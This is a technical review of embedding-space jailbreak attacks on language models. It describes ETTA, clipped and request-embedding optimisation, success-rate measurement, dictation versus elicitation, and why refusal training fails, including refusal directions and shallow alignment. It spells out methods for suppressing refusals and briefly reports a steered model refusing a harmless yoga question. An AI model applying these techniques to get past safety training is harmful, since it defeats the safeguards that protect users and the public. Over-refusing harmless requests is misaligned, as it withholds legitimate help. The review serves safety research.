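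Optimising for a long time can make the attack less effective, because the vectors become so specialised in producing the target opening that the model produces nothing sensible after it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama and a more extreme version of the attack. They left out the request and optimised the whole input from scratch, so only the target opening named the subject.

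Their remedy, clipping, limits each number to a range set by the vocabulary. If μⱼ is the average of the j-th number over all token embeddings, σⱼ is its standard deviation and c is a constant, then after every iteration

aⱼ ← the nearest value to aⱼ between μⱼ − cσⱼ and μⱼ + cσⱼ

The vectors still match no token, but they can't drift far from the region that tokens occupy.

Without clipping, the success rate with 40 input vectors fell from 83% after 100 iterations to 62% after 1,000. With clipping, it was 83% after 1,000 iterations, so clipping mainly helps an attacker who runs the optimisation for too long. The decline without clipping was worst with 100 vectors, where the success rate fell from 72% after 100 iterations to 18% after 1,000.

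The attack worked better with shorter inputs. A single unclipped vector, with no request, succeeded 68% of the time after 100 iterations and 88% after 1,000. The attack almost never worked when the vector was tightly clipped, presumably because one vector has to move a long way to have the same effect as forty.

For these rates, an answer counted as a success if it began with the target, contained none of the listed refusal phrases and did not consist mostly of repeated tokens after the opening. Nobody judged whether the answers were harmful, so the comparisons between settings are more useful than the rates themselves.

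### Removing the "toxic" part of a word

Zhang and colleagues' attack, ETTA, changes the embeddings of dangerous words in the request so that the model no longer reacts to them as dangerous, while trying to preserve their meaning. It doesn't optimise for a particular opening to the response.

They started with 50 words that made Llama-2-7B refuse when inserted into a fixed sentence and 50 that did not. A linear classifier, which separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, distinguished the two sets of embeddings with 97.5% accuracy. Words far on the "toxic" side of the boundary led to refusal, words far on the other side led to compliance, and words closer to the boundary gave mixed results.

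ETTA then learns a matrix M that re-expresses a word's embedding e as one number t, which measures toxicity, and a remainder r, which should hold everything else. The attack lowers t and converts the result back:

Me = (t, r), then e′ = M⁻¹(t − μ, r)

If the amount μ is too small, the model still refuses, and if it is too large, the word loses its meaning. In one failed attempt, the embedding of a weapon's name moved towards "Bombay", and the model described a brand of gin. ETTA therefore uses another language model, GPT-4o, to check each answer, and raises μ if the answer is a refusal or lowers it if the answer is off the subject. This requires no gradients through the attacked model.

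Across five open-weight models, ETTA succeeded on an average of 88.61% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an older benchmark, ranging from 84.81% on Llama-3.2-3B to 95.19% on Gemma-2-9B. The alteration also makes models answer some harmless questions less accurately. When Zhang and colleagues left it on during ordinary tests, accuracy fell by an average of 5.63 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 7.77 on MMLU, which tests general knowledge.

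Much of ETTA's success comes from the search. It succeeded on 89% of requests with at most 50 attempts at finding μ, but on 61% with at most 20. When keyword matching replaced GPT-4o to guide the search, the average success rate fell to 36%. GPT-4o also classified the final answers as successes or failures, so the search favoured answers that GPT-4o would classify as successes, and GPT-4o's mistakes could have inflated the result.

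The classifier's accuracy is also weaker support for the theory behind ETTA than it seems. Zhang and colleagues reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions before fitting the classifier. In 50 dimensions, if 100 points are randomly split into two groups, a flat boundary can separate the groups perfectly more than half the time. The 97.5% accuracy therefore supports the theory only if they measured it on words the classifier had not seen. The attack's success is better evidence, because lowering t did change the models' behaviour.

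### Optimising the request's own embeddings

The most recent variant, from April 2026, returns to gradient descent but adds no extra vectors. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, adjust the embeddings of the request itself. They add a penalty to the loss to stop the request from losing its meaning:

L(E) + λ‖E − E₀‖²

E₀ contains the original embeddings, E contains the altered ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving E away from E₀. The changes were so small that every altered vector was still closest to its original token. Converting the vectors back into text would therefore reproduce the user's request exactly.

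The 2023 paper by Schwinn and colleagues already mentioned optimising all the embeddings in the prompt as an option, so the later paper isn't quite right to present this as a step that earlier work had avoided. The penalty and the repeated passes are new. If an attack fails, the method starts again from the original request with a different target, up to three times. Each new target extends the agreeable opening a little way into the structure of a full answer.

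GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged every answer, and an answer counted as harmful only if both rated it harmful. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of AdvBench requests and 38% to 50% of HarmBench requests, depending on the model. It succeeded more often than appended vectors, GCG and another token-level attack on all four models and both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues conclude that changing the request works better than appending vectors to it. Their results don't establish this, because their method had up to four passes per request while the other methods had one. For the first pass alone, they report only keyword matching, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, the first pass did worse than appended vectors in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. Keyword matching is unreliable, as they show, but the extra passes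 could account for much of their method's advantage.

The two judges agreed that 64% of the answers the attack produced were harmful and disagreed about another 14%. About 19% contained no refusal phrase but were harmless, because the model changed the subject, wrote fiction or produced an empty outline. So even an attack that preserves the request often fails to get a useful answer.

### Why later tests found lower success rates

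In October 2026, Dubey and colleagues compared optimised embeddings with noise. The optimised embeddings succeeded on an average of 81% of requests across six models, well below the 100% in the 2024 study. On Llama-3.1-8B, they succeeded on 58%.

Other groups had also found lower rates. The table gives the results for attacks that optimise embeddings towards a target answer.

| Test | Where the vectors go | Requests | Who or what decides | Success rate |
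| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schwinn and colleagues, 2024 | After the request | HarmBench, standard | HarmBench's judge model, any of 20 checks | 100% on every model |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | After the request | AdvBench | GPT-4o | 42–89% |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | After the request | AdvBench | Two judges who must agree | 18–49% |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | After the request | HarmBench, all text | Two judges who must agree | 17–39% |
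| Easley and Farquhar, 2026 | In place of the request's own | Their own selection | A judge model | 94–95% |
| Dubey and colleagues, 2026 | After the request | JailbreakBench | Claude Opus 4.6 and a human reader | 58–100% |

Results differ most for Llama-2-7B, where the 2024 study found a 100% success rate and Li and colleagues found 39% on HarmBench. Such differences are common in the field. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for standardising these tests, attributes them to bugs, inconsistent assumptions about the attacker, different selections of requests, and judging criteria that vary or go unreported. All of these may matter here, and the published results give some idea of how much each could contribute.

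An attack can stop refusals without producing harmful answers. When Li and colleagues tested appended vectors on Llama-3.2-3B, 83% of the answers to AdvBench requests contained no refusal phrase, but the two judges agreed that only 18% were harmful. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B often repeated the agreeable opening and then added a safety disclaimer. A judge that gives too much weight to an agreeable opening would therefore score this attack much higher than a careful judge would.

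Requiring both judges to call an answer harmful explains only part of the gap on Llama-2-7B. The judges disagreed on 14% of the HarmBench answers, so counting every disputed answer as harmful would raise the success rate from 39% to about 53%.

The 2024 study checked 20 different sets of vectors per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer. Dubey and colleagues also ran each attack 20 times per request, but they describe the changes made by the optimised attacks as deterministic, so their 20 runs appear to have reused one final set of vectors. Those runs typically gave the same kind of answer. If the final set was over-optimised, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, rerunning it would not help. An attacker who saved the vectors at several points during optimisation could succeed on a request where the final set produced only repetition.

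False alarms by the judge may also have contributed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that false alarms disproportionately inflate the success rates of attacks that generate many candidate answers, and it recommends counting a success only after several answers to the same request have been flagged. The 2024 study required only one flagged answer, and its judge had a high false positive rate. That judge rarely mistakes plain refusals for harmful answers, but false alarms on other harmless answers could easily have added several percentage points to the success rate.

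The success rate depends partly on which requests are tested. Li and colleagues ran their attack on two benchmarks with the same four models and the same judges, and it averaged 75% on AdvBench but 46% on HarmBench. More than a third of the HarmBench requests failed on all four models. HarmBench's full text set includes requests to recite copyrighted works, which a small model may be unable to do even if it doesn't refuse. Schwinn and colleagues used only HarmBench's standard requests, which exclude these. JailbreakBench, which Dubey and colleagues used, also has difficult requests, such as those for treatment plans that some models produced only in response to noise.

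Dubey and colleagues don't say how many iterations they used to optimise the embeddings or how many vectors they inserted. Both choices can change the result greatly, as the clipping experiments show, and more iterations are not always better. The result also depends on whether the model has to write the agreeable opening itself, as it did in the tests by Li and colleagues but not in the 2024 study.

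One result suggests that the 2026 version of the attack was poorly tuned. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 99% of the JailbreakBench requests with no attack, but to only 70% with optimised embeddings. So on at least 29 requests, the attack prevented a harmful answer that the model would otherwise have given within 20 tries. The inserted vectors probably spoiled the answers, since refusal training can hardly explain the drop. Some of the failures on Llama-3.1-8B may have the same cause.

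The test by Easley and Farquhar supports this. Their embedding attack succeeded on 93.8% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 58% success rate. They let the attacker control all the embeddings of the request and designed the attack as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve, so it is stronger than appending a short block. Even so, the result shows that the 58% rate reflects the limits of one implementation more than any robustness in the model.

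## Is the harmful content drawn from the model or supplied by the attacker?

A success rate counts harmful answers regardless of where their content came from. Gradient descent can make a model write almost any chosen text, including text the attacker supplied in full. If someone optimises vectors until a model reproduces a recipe they already have, the output is dictated, and the model may never have learned the recipe or had any tendency to give it out. If the vectors only stop the model from refusing, and the model fills in the recipe from its training, the output is elicited. Elicited output is the more serious problem because it can give people information they didn't have.

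### How much text a vector can dictate

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how many tokens an attacker can dictate by controlling a given number of input vectors. Both the prompt and the target were strings of random tokens, so the model had no reason to produce the target on its own. Gradient descent then adjusted the embeddings of the first *a* tokens of the prompt to make the target more likely. The longest target that worked grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

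t_max = κa

Here t_max is the length of that target in tokens, and κ, the "attack multiplier", is the number of tokens an attacker can dictate with one vector. The conference version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), reports measurements for eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, an attacker could dictate about 124 tokens with one vector and about 910 with eight.

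These lengths overstate how much text an attacker can dictate word for word. Fort scored each run by the share of target tokens the model predicted correctly, and defined t_max as the length at which that share fell to 50%.

Fort explains κ by counting bits. An input vector has d numbers with p bits each, so someone who controls it controls dp bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes log₂ V bits, so dictating κ tokens takes κ log₂ V bits. If each bit of output costs χ bits of input, then dp = χκ log₂ V, and therefore

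κ = dp / (χ log₂ V)

Fort calls χ the "attack resistance". In a model with d = 1,024, p = 16, V = 50,000 and χ = 20, one vector has 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 bits. Each output token has log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and controlling it takes 20 × 15.6 = 312 bits of input. One vector can therefore control 16,384 / 312 ≈ 52 tokens, or a couple of sentences. The Pythia model with d = 1,024 was somewhat less resistant, with a measured χ of 15, and one vector controlled about 70 tokens.

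(Both versions of the paper say that a vector with d = 512 can take 2²⁰⁴⁸ values. But 512 × 16 is 8,192, so the number should be 2⁸¹⁹². The slip doesn't affect the formula.)

Fort calculated χ from the measured κ, so the formula is less of a prediction than it looks. Its main claim is that χ hardly varies between models. That holds fairly well within the Pythia family, where χ ranges from 15 to 25. But Phi-1, a Microsoft model with the same d and nearly the same vocabulary as Pythia-1.4B, has a χ of 49, and one vector controlled only 43 tokens. For a model that nobody has measured, the formula gives little more than a rough estimate.

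Ordinary tokens give an attacker far less control than freely chosen vectors. On the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, Fort needed about eight input tokens to dictate one output token, while one vector dictated 24, a ratio of about 200 to 1. The vector has 525 times as many bits as a choice of token, so the difference in bits roughly predicts the size of the gap.

### Predictable text takes up less room

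Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues later found that one vector can hold much longer texts (*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, 2025). They put a single vector in front of an otherwise empty input and optimised it until the model reproduced a chosen passage with at least 99% of its tokens correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens of prose from books and 792 tokens of random English words. Fort's formula with χ = 20 would give about 193 tokens for this model.

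Most of the difference probably comes from the type of text. The formula assumes that every token is unpredictable, as in a random string. In real prose, the model can predict many of the tokens by itself, so the vector only has to supply the rest. Kuratov and colleagues measured the vector's contribution as the drop in the model's uncertainty about the passage when the vector is present. By that measure, one vector supplied nearly the same amount for prose (about 4,900 bits) as for random words (about 4,500). The vector has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so each bit of output took 13 or 14 bits of input, a little below Fort's range. The same calculation gives 25 to 41 for the Pythia models in the study.

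The amount of text that can be stored grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Sixteen vectors were enough for a small Llama model to reproduce 7,168 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues also tested fan fiction published online after the models' release, and a vector could hold about as much of it as of old books that were probably in the training data. So the fact that a model can recite a passage from an optimised vector is not evidence that it has seen the passage before.

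A short block of vectors therefore has ample room for a complete harmful answer, if the attacker has one to put in.

### When the target contains the answer

This is a problem for researchers who use optimised vectors to check what a model knows. They usually do so to test unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. If an attack still extracts the knowledge, the unlearning seems to have failed.

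In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested that reasoning with TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. They optimised vectors to produce the correct answer to each question and counted the vectors needed. Llama-2 models that had learned the answers needed 2.95 vectors on average. Models that had learned and then unlearned them needed 3.06 to 3.40, depending on the unlearning method, and a model that had never seen the questions needed 3.07. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the attack could not distinguish a model that knew the answers from one that had never seen the questions. A single vector could also force a model to write 150 random characters, and ten could force more than 400.

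This result is decisive for attacks whose target is the answer itself. Chen and colleagues also present it as a problem for the 2024 embedding study, but it is much less convincing there because the targets in that study's question-answering tests did not contain the answers.

An attack can also supply some information less directly. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier experiment in which an optimised prompt of 100 ordinary tokens raised an unlearned model's score on a biology test to nearly 55%. The paper estimates that the model's correct answers amount to about 1,430 bits (1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55) and that the prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, so the prompt could have contained the answers.

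The prompt had room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contained them. The optimiser was given fewer than ten of the questions, so it had no direct source for the other answers. Feng and colleagues then tested a case where it did. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test until it had memorised the answers, optimised a prompt against that copy and gave the prompt to the original model, whose score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may contain some answers from the copy, but it may also just have made the model better at multiple-choice questions. Format mattered a great deal in another of their experiments, where an unlearned model with an optimised prompt scored 53.9% when it only had to pick a letter and 26.3% when it had to write out the answer.

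They recommend that any such test add as little new information to the model as possible and disclose how much it could have added. By that standard, it matters exactly what an embedding attack gives the optimiser.

### What the attacker puts in

The main embedding attack optimises vectors only to produce an opening that agrees to the request, so the finished vectors depend on the request, that opening, their starting values and the model's weights. Any detail in the answer that isn't in the request, the opening or the starting values must therefore come from the weights or be made up. This is true however much information a vector could hold, because the attack never optimises for the answer itself.

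Universal attacks are even harder to explain as dictation, because they also work on requests that weren't used to find them. Fort's experiments suggest that a single set of vectors could dictate only short answers even to the requests used to find it. When one set had to produce a different target for each of n prompts, the length of target it could produce fell in proportion to 1/n (tested for up to eight prompts). At that rate, a vector that can dictate 200 tokens for one prompt can dictate only about two for each of 100 prompts. Yet Schwinn and colleagues print sample harmful answers several sentences long from a universal attack with a single vector. The vector must be doing something more general, such as pushing the model towards compliance.

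With random noise, the case for elicitation is stronger still. Nobody optimises the noise towards anything, so it can't carry information about the answer.

An attacker can also add a little information by choosing among several answers. Picking one answer out of K adds at most log₂ K bits, which is 4.3 bits for 20 tries and 7.3 bits for 160, the most tries that any request needed in the noise experiment. A 300-token answer contains about 900 bits at three bits per token, so the choice accounts for less than 1% of it. Choosing matters much more when the correct answer is short. The answer to a four-way multiple-choice question contains only two bits, and a handful of tries will usually include the right letter.

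None of this shows that a model was inclined to give the harmful answer. Optimising towards an agreeable opening pushes the model to agree, so a harmful answer produced this way is evidence of what the model can produce under pressure, but very little evidence of what it would do otherwise. Because noise doesn't push towards agreement in particular, a harmful answer under noise is somewhat better evidence of a tendency that refusal training had hidden, although the user still had to ask for the harmful content.

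### The Harry Potter test

Harmful requests are a poor way to test directly whether an attack draws knowledge out of the model, because the researchers often don't know the right answer. Schwinn and colleagues used facts about Harry Potter instead. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the books, and wrote 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of the village near Hogwarts. They optimised vectors to make the model begin its reply with words that didn't contain the answer, such as "Indeed, the village is named", and checked whether the correct keyword appeared in the rest of the reply.

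| Model | Attack | What counts as correct | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | One answer | 34.5% |
| Unlearned | None | One answer | 3.6% |
| Unlearned | None, with repeated sampling | Any of 100 answers | 27.8% |
| Unlearned | Optimised vectors | Any answer during optimisation | 30.9% |
| Unlearned | Vectors optimised on other questions | Any answer during optimisation | 28.6% |
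| Unlearned | Optimised vectors and repeated sampling | Any answer | 38.2% |

The attack raised the model's accuracy on material it had supposedly forgotten from 3.6% to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. The attacked model's score is not directly comparable with the original's, though, because the attacked model had many more chances to answer correctly. As in the jailbreak tests, one success at any check was enough, and Schwinn and colleagues also read out text from the model's intermediate layers. The original model's score came from a single ordinary answer.

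A fairer comparison is with the unlearned model given 100 tries and no attack, which got 27.8% of the questions right. The vectors raised that by about three percentage points, or two questions out of 55, so most of the apparent recovery comes from trying many times. The original model would presumably also have scored higher with 100 tries, and without that score we can't tell how much knowledge the unlearning had removed.

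The test is still good evidence that the answers came from the model. Vectors optimised on a quarter of the questions worked almost as well on the other three quarters, scoring 28.6%, or 23.8% without the intermediate layers. When the attack optimised separate vectors for each question, adding more lowered the score, from 25.5% with one vector to 21.8% with five and 20% with twenty. If the vectors had been supplying the answers, adding more should have raised the score.

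Keyword matching made the scoring generous, though. When asked for the name of the three-headed dog in the first book, the attacked model gave several wrong or empty answers before "Fluffy". The reply contained the keyword, but someone who didn't already know the name could not have confidently picked it out.

Schwinn and colleagues ran a similar test on TOFU and scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures an answer's word overlap with a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without an attack, and between 0.49 and 0.54 with optimised vectors. The opening was the same for every question and contained nothing about the fictional authors in TOFU. However, Schwinn and colleagues report no score for a model that had never learned about these authors. The vectors might also raise such a model's score by making it guess on topic instead of rambling,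 so it's hard to tell how much of the increase is recovered knowledge.

### Continuing a book

In a smaller experiment, Schwinn and colleagues tried to extract training text from Llama-3-8B, with no unlearning involved. They split part of the first Harry Potter book into pairs of sentences and optimised one universal set of vectors on 527 pairs, so that the model would continue the first sentence of each pair with the second. On 100 other pairs, the vectors raised the ROUGE-1 score from 0.11 to 0.22.

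This time the target was the text itself, so the vectors could encode much of what the 527 training pairs contained, including the characters' names and the style of the dialogue. Those would increase the word overlap on the unseen pairs even if the model had memorised nothing. A score of 0.22 is also far from a word-for-word copy. The experiment would have been more informative with a control, such as a new story in the same style that the model could not have seen. The result is weak evidence that embedding attacks can extract memorised text, and Schwinn and colleagues call it preliminary.

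### Are the answers correct?

Elicited content can be wrong. Judges in the embedding experiments rate whether an answer is harmful, not whether it is true, and Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether their attack increases hallucination. An increase would be unsurprising, because an opening that promises a step-by-step guide leads the model to write one, even if it hasn't learned the steps.

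Answers that don't refuse a request often still fail to fulfil it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. One of its two datasets had 330 answers to text-based attacks on GPT-4o mini. None were refusals, but people had labelled only 73 as successful. Of the answers that the JailbreakBench judging method marked as successful, 64.7% were also successful according to the human labels. The best judge, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, marked only 3.9% of the failed answers as successful. But the human labels record whether an answer fulfils the request, so a confident, detailed and false answer could still be labelled successful.

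To measure correctness, researchers need harmful questions with known answers, or harmless questions that a model refuses. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, took the latter route. They made Llama models refuse maths and biology questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

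tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so a refusal doesn't count as a mistake. On school maths problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally got 93.9% right. An attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt until it works, had a tax of 91%, meaning that the model lost 91% of its normal accuracy and got only about 8% right. Other attacks, including one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance, had almost no tax. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax.

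Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones. Newer evidence from Anthropic suggests that larger models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 with the longest thinking time lost only 7.7%. Accuracy fell more on questions that require a lot of reasoning than on questions that mostly require recall.

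The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. In the Anthropic study, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks put the request in some kind of cipher, which a stronger model is better at decoding. Rewriting a prompt can lose or distort part of the question, and a stronger model can't recover what was lost. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best result from ten phrasings of each question, so their figures apply more to a persistent attacker than a typical one. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% of its performance under a subset of the jailbreaks.

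Neither study included an embedding attack, so any estimate of its effect on accuracy has to rely on similar methods. Vectors placed after a request leave its wording intact, as does the suffix in GCG, the token-level attack. Zhu and colleagues found that GCG caused almost no loss of accuracy in any of the Claude models. Appended vectors might reduce accuracy just as little if the attacker stops optimising early, but long optimisation can ruin the answers.

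Attacks that change the request's own embeddings probably reduce accuracy more than attacks that leave them unchanged, since ETTA lowered accuracy even on ordinary tests. Random noise disturbs every word of the request, and at the levels that best suppress refusal, it may well obscure the names and quantities that a correct answer depends on. The models in the noise experiment were also small, so even an answer that addressed the original request would be limited to what they know.

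## Why does refusal training fail to cover these inputs?

There are four main explanations. Refusal training uses only token embeddings, so it may not control what a model does with other vectors. Refusal may depend on a small part of the model's internal activity that is easy to disturb. Training may mainly change the first few words of an answer, so a model that gets past them without refusing goes on to answer the request. An attacker who can set every number in a vector has far more options than one who must choose tokens. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they differ on which attacks should work.

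### Far from any token, or just not a token

Refusal training may fail to cover injected vectors because they are unlike the inputs on which the model learned to refuse. If this strong form of the coverage argument is right, successful attacks should end up far from any token's embedding, and ordinary text should be safe.

Neither prediction holds up well. Easley and Farquhar wanted to limit the strength of their embedding attack, and the obvious way was to restrict how far the vectors could move. But the vectors in successful attacks had barely moved, so there was almost nothing to restrict. Their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was very close to 1, and so was the ratio of their lengths. In the attack by Li, Fung and colleagues, too, every altered vector was still closest to its original token.

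Random edits to ordinary text also weaken refusal, even though every vector in an edited prompt comes from the embedding table. Vega and colleagues do not establish why. This objection is the weaker of the two, because most of the edits' effect disappeared when the unedited prompt was given as many tries. A misspelt request is also an unusual sequence of tokens, so refusal training may not have covered it either.

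Refusal training sets a model's response at the training inputs, but not how quickly the response changes around them. Suppose a model refuses when some score is above 0, and training has raised the score to 0.9 at the point x = 1. If the score falls by 1 for each unit of x, moving to x = 1.02 lowers it to 0.88. If it falls by 50 per unit, the same move lowers it to −0.1 and the model complies. The model fits the training data equally well in both cases. An attack can therefore succeed with vectors that are very close to a token's embedding but don't match it exactly.

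The model also learned grammar, facts and reasoning from token embeddings alone, yet these often still work on injected embeddings when refusal fails. Limited training coverage doesn't explain that difference, which is a bigger gap in the explanation.

### One direction, or a few

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group at a given layer and position, and took the difference:

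r = (mean activation, harmful) − (mean activation, harmless)

This gave one candidate direction for each layer and position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on other instructions. To remove it from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. For example, if x is (2, 1) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), then r̂ · x is 2 and x′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂.

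When they did this at every layer and position, the models refused far fewer harmful requests and produced unsafe answers. Adding r at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction barely affected most other abilities. Llama-3-70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school maths. Accuracy fell more on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes. The small overall effect is what one would expect if refusal is a small, separable addition to the model, and it supplies the step missing from the coverage argument.

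An attack on the input can also reduce activity along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues appended one optimised suffix of ordinary tokens to 128 harmful requests given to a small Qwen model. This activity fell to about the level for harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contributed most to the activity had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The test covered only one suffix and one model, but *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six other kinds of text jailbreak also usually reduced activity along a refusal direction. The result for random suffixes also adds weak evidence that nokens beside an intact request would have little effect.

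Refusal can't depend entirely on a single direction, because a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) can bring it back in models that can no longer produce that direction. Arditi and colleagues also edited the models' weights to prevent them from producing it, then tested them on HarmBench. The edited Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without its default system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. For Llama-2-70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%.

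Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for more directions. They found refusal cones, which are sets of directions of the form

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

where the b's are at right angles to each other and every direction in the set controls refusal. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, though the less effective directions in a cone grew weaker as its dimension increased.

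Directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions where removing one leaves the activity along the other unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma-2-2B, removing at least four of these together worked better than removing the standard direction. A suffix of ordinary tokens optimised to suppress one of them succeeded on 36% of requests, so input text can influence these directions too.

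Different kinds of refusal also have somewhat different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the directions for eleven kinds and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Even a handful of directions is few in a space with thousands of dimensions. Refusal also seems fairly concentrated in the weights. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from refusal-trained models into their counterparts without refusal training. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP layers, especially those in the middle of the network. MLP layers process each position separately.

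### What steering vectors add

Steering tests this explanation more directly, because researchers can measure how much a steering vector overlaps with the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* compared this overlap with how much each vector changed the success rate of a simple text jailbreak. In five of six models, the more a vector pointed against the refusal direction, the more it raised the success rate, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship. The published statistics imply that each correlation is based on only about nine vectors, but the pattern appears in three model families.

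The same study then removed the part of each vector that overlapped with the refusal direction. In the five larger models, the effect on safety shrank by only about 15–25%, though it should have disappeared if that direction were the only route. The vectors may also have overlapped with other refusal directions, or later layers may have rebuilt the removed part.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used optimisation to find a better direction to remove, one whose removal would restore refusal without losing the vector's intended effect or increasing refusals of harmless requests. The table gives average attack success rates.

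| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steering | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Steering, standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Steering, learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing one learned direction undid nearly all the damage, so the damage is narrow, but the standard refusal direction often doesn't capture it. The optimisation went further than undoing the damage because it also rewarded refusing more than the unsteered model did. This is probably why both Qwen models ended up safer than they started.

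Li and Kasneci measured refusal during this optimisation using only the first four tokens of each answer. This was enough to make whole answers safer, which fits the idea that refusal depends heavily on how an answer begins.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. They gave refusal-trained models and their untrained counterparts the same harmful requests and answers. At each position in an answer they compared the two models' predictions for the next token by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

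D = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the trained and untrained models give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero if both models give every token the same probability. With only two tokens, probabilities of (0.98, 0.02) and (0.05, 0.95) give a divergence of about 2.84, while (0.55, 0.45) and (0.5, 0.5) give about 0.005. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

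Those few tokens strongly affect whether a model refuses. Llama-2-7B without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started a refusal-trained model's replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

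Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse beyond the opening of its response. People rarely write examples in which someone begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so it is never penalised for what it would write next. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, gradient descent mostly changes predictions for early tokens and leaves those for later tokens close to what they were before training.

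Steering produces a similar pattern. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from harmless data to make models more compliant or to make them answer in JSON, a structured data format. Compliance steering raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised Llama-2-7B's from 0% to 11.5%. Both kinds of steering changed the models' predictions most in the first few tokens, where an answer that has to start with a curly bracket has no room for a refusal such as "I cannot".

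Xiong and colleagues also report that steering moved about 60% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a boundary inside the model. They drew that boundary on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which distorts distances, so the exact share means little. The evidence from the first tokens is stronger.

Shallow refusal is a particularly good explanation for embedding attacks that optimise for an agreeable opening. It also suggests why a universal attack is possible, since agreeing to one request looks much like agreeing to another. But an agreeable opening is often not enough to produce harmful output. Zhang and colleagues found safety disclaimers after such openings, which suggests that some of what the model learned from refusal training applies beyond the first few words.

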